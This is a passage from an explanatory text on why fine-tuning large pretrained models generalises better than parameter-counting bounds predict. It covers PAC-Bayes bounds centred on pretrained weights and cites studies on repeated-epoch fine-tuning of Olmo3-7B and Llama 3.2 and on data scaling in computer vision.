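With 2,000 examples, the larger backbone performs worse because its 1,024 features put it too close to the interpolation threshold. A penalty on the head's weights would reduce this disadvantage. The balance formula does not depend on the number of parameters inside the backbone, so it gives no reason to prefer a small backbone over a larger one that has the same number of features and represents the task better.

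For full tuning, a bound that counts all P parameters does not account for where training starts. A PAC-Bayes bound can centre its prior on the pretrained weights, so its complexity term depends on how far the weights move from them. With noise of 0.1 per weight, as in the earlier example, moving the weights a distance of 2 gives a complexity of 200 nats. For 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap is then about 0.1, whatever the size of the backbone. Whether a particular backbone tolerates this much noise has to be measured.

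Tuning all of a network's parameters on a very small dataset can work far better than the counting bound suggests. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tunes language models on worked examples of long step-by-step reasoning. In one comparison, it trains Olmo3-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, either for many epochs on 200 examples or for one epoch on larger datasets, with the same number of training steps. It concludes that repeating a small dataset can work better even when more data are available. At one bit per parameter, the counting bound on the generalisation gap for 200 examples would be about 3,500.

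Kim and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3% to 30.6% with the standard settings, and to 35.8% with smaller batches and repeated epochs. Averaging eight such models raised accuracy to 40.6%, slightly more than one model achieved when trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay, which was essential when training from scratch, did not help, possibly because the pretrained starting point already restricts which solutions training finds.

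These two comparisons vary the data and the training method but keep the same backbone, so they do not measure the benefit of a larger backbone. For image models, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) concludes that larger networks with early stopping generally do better when there are enough labelled examples and little label noise. It does not determine how large a model should be when there are few labelled examples.
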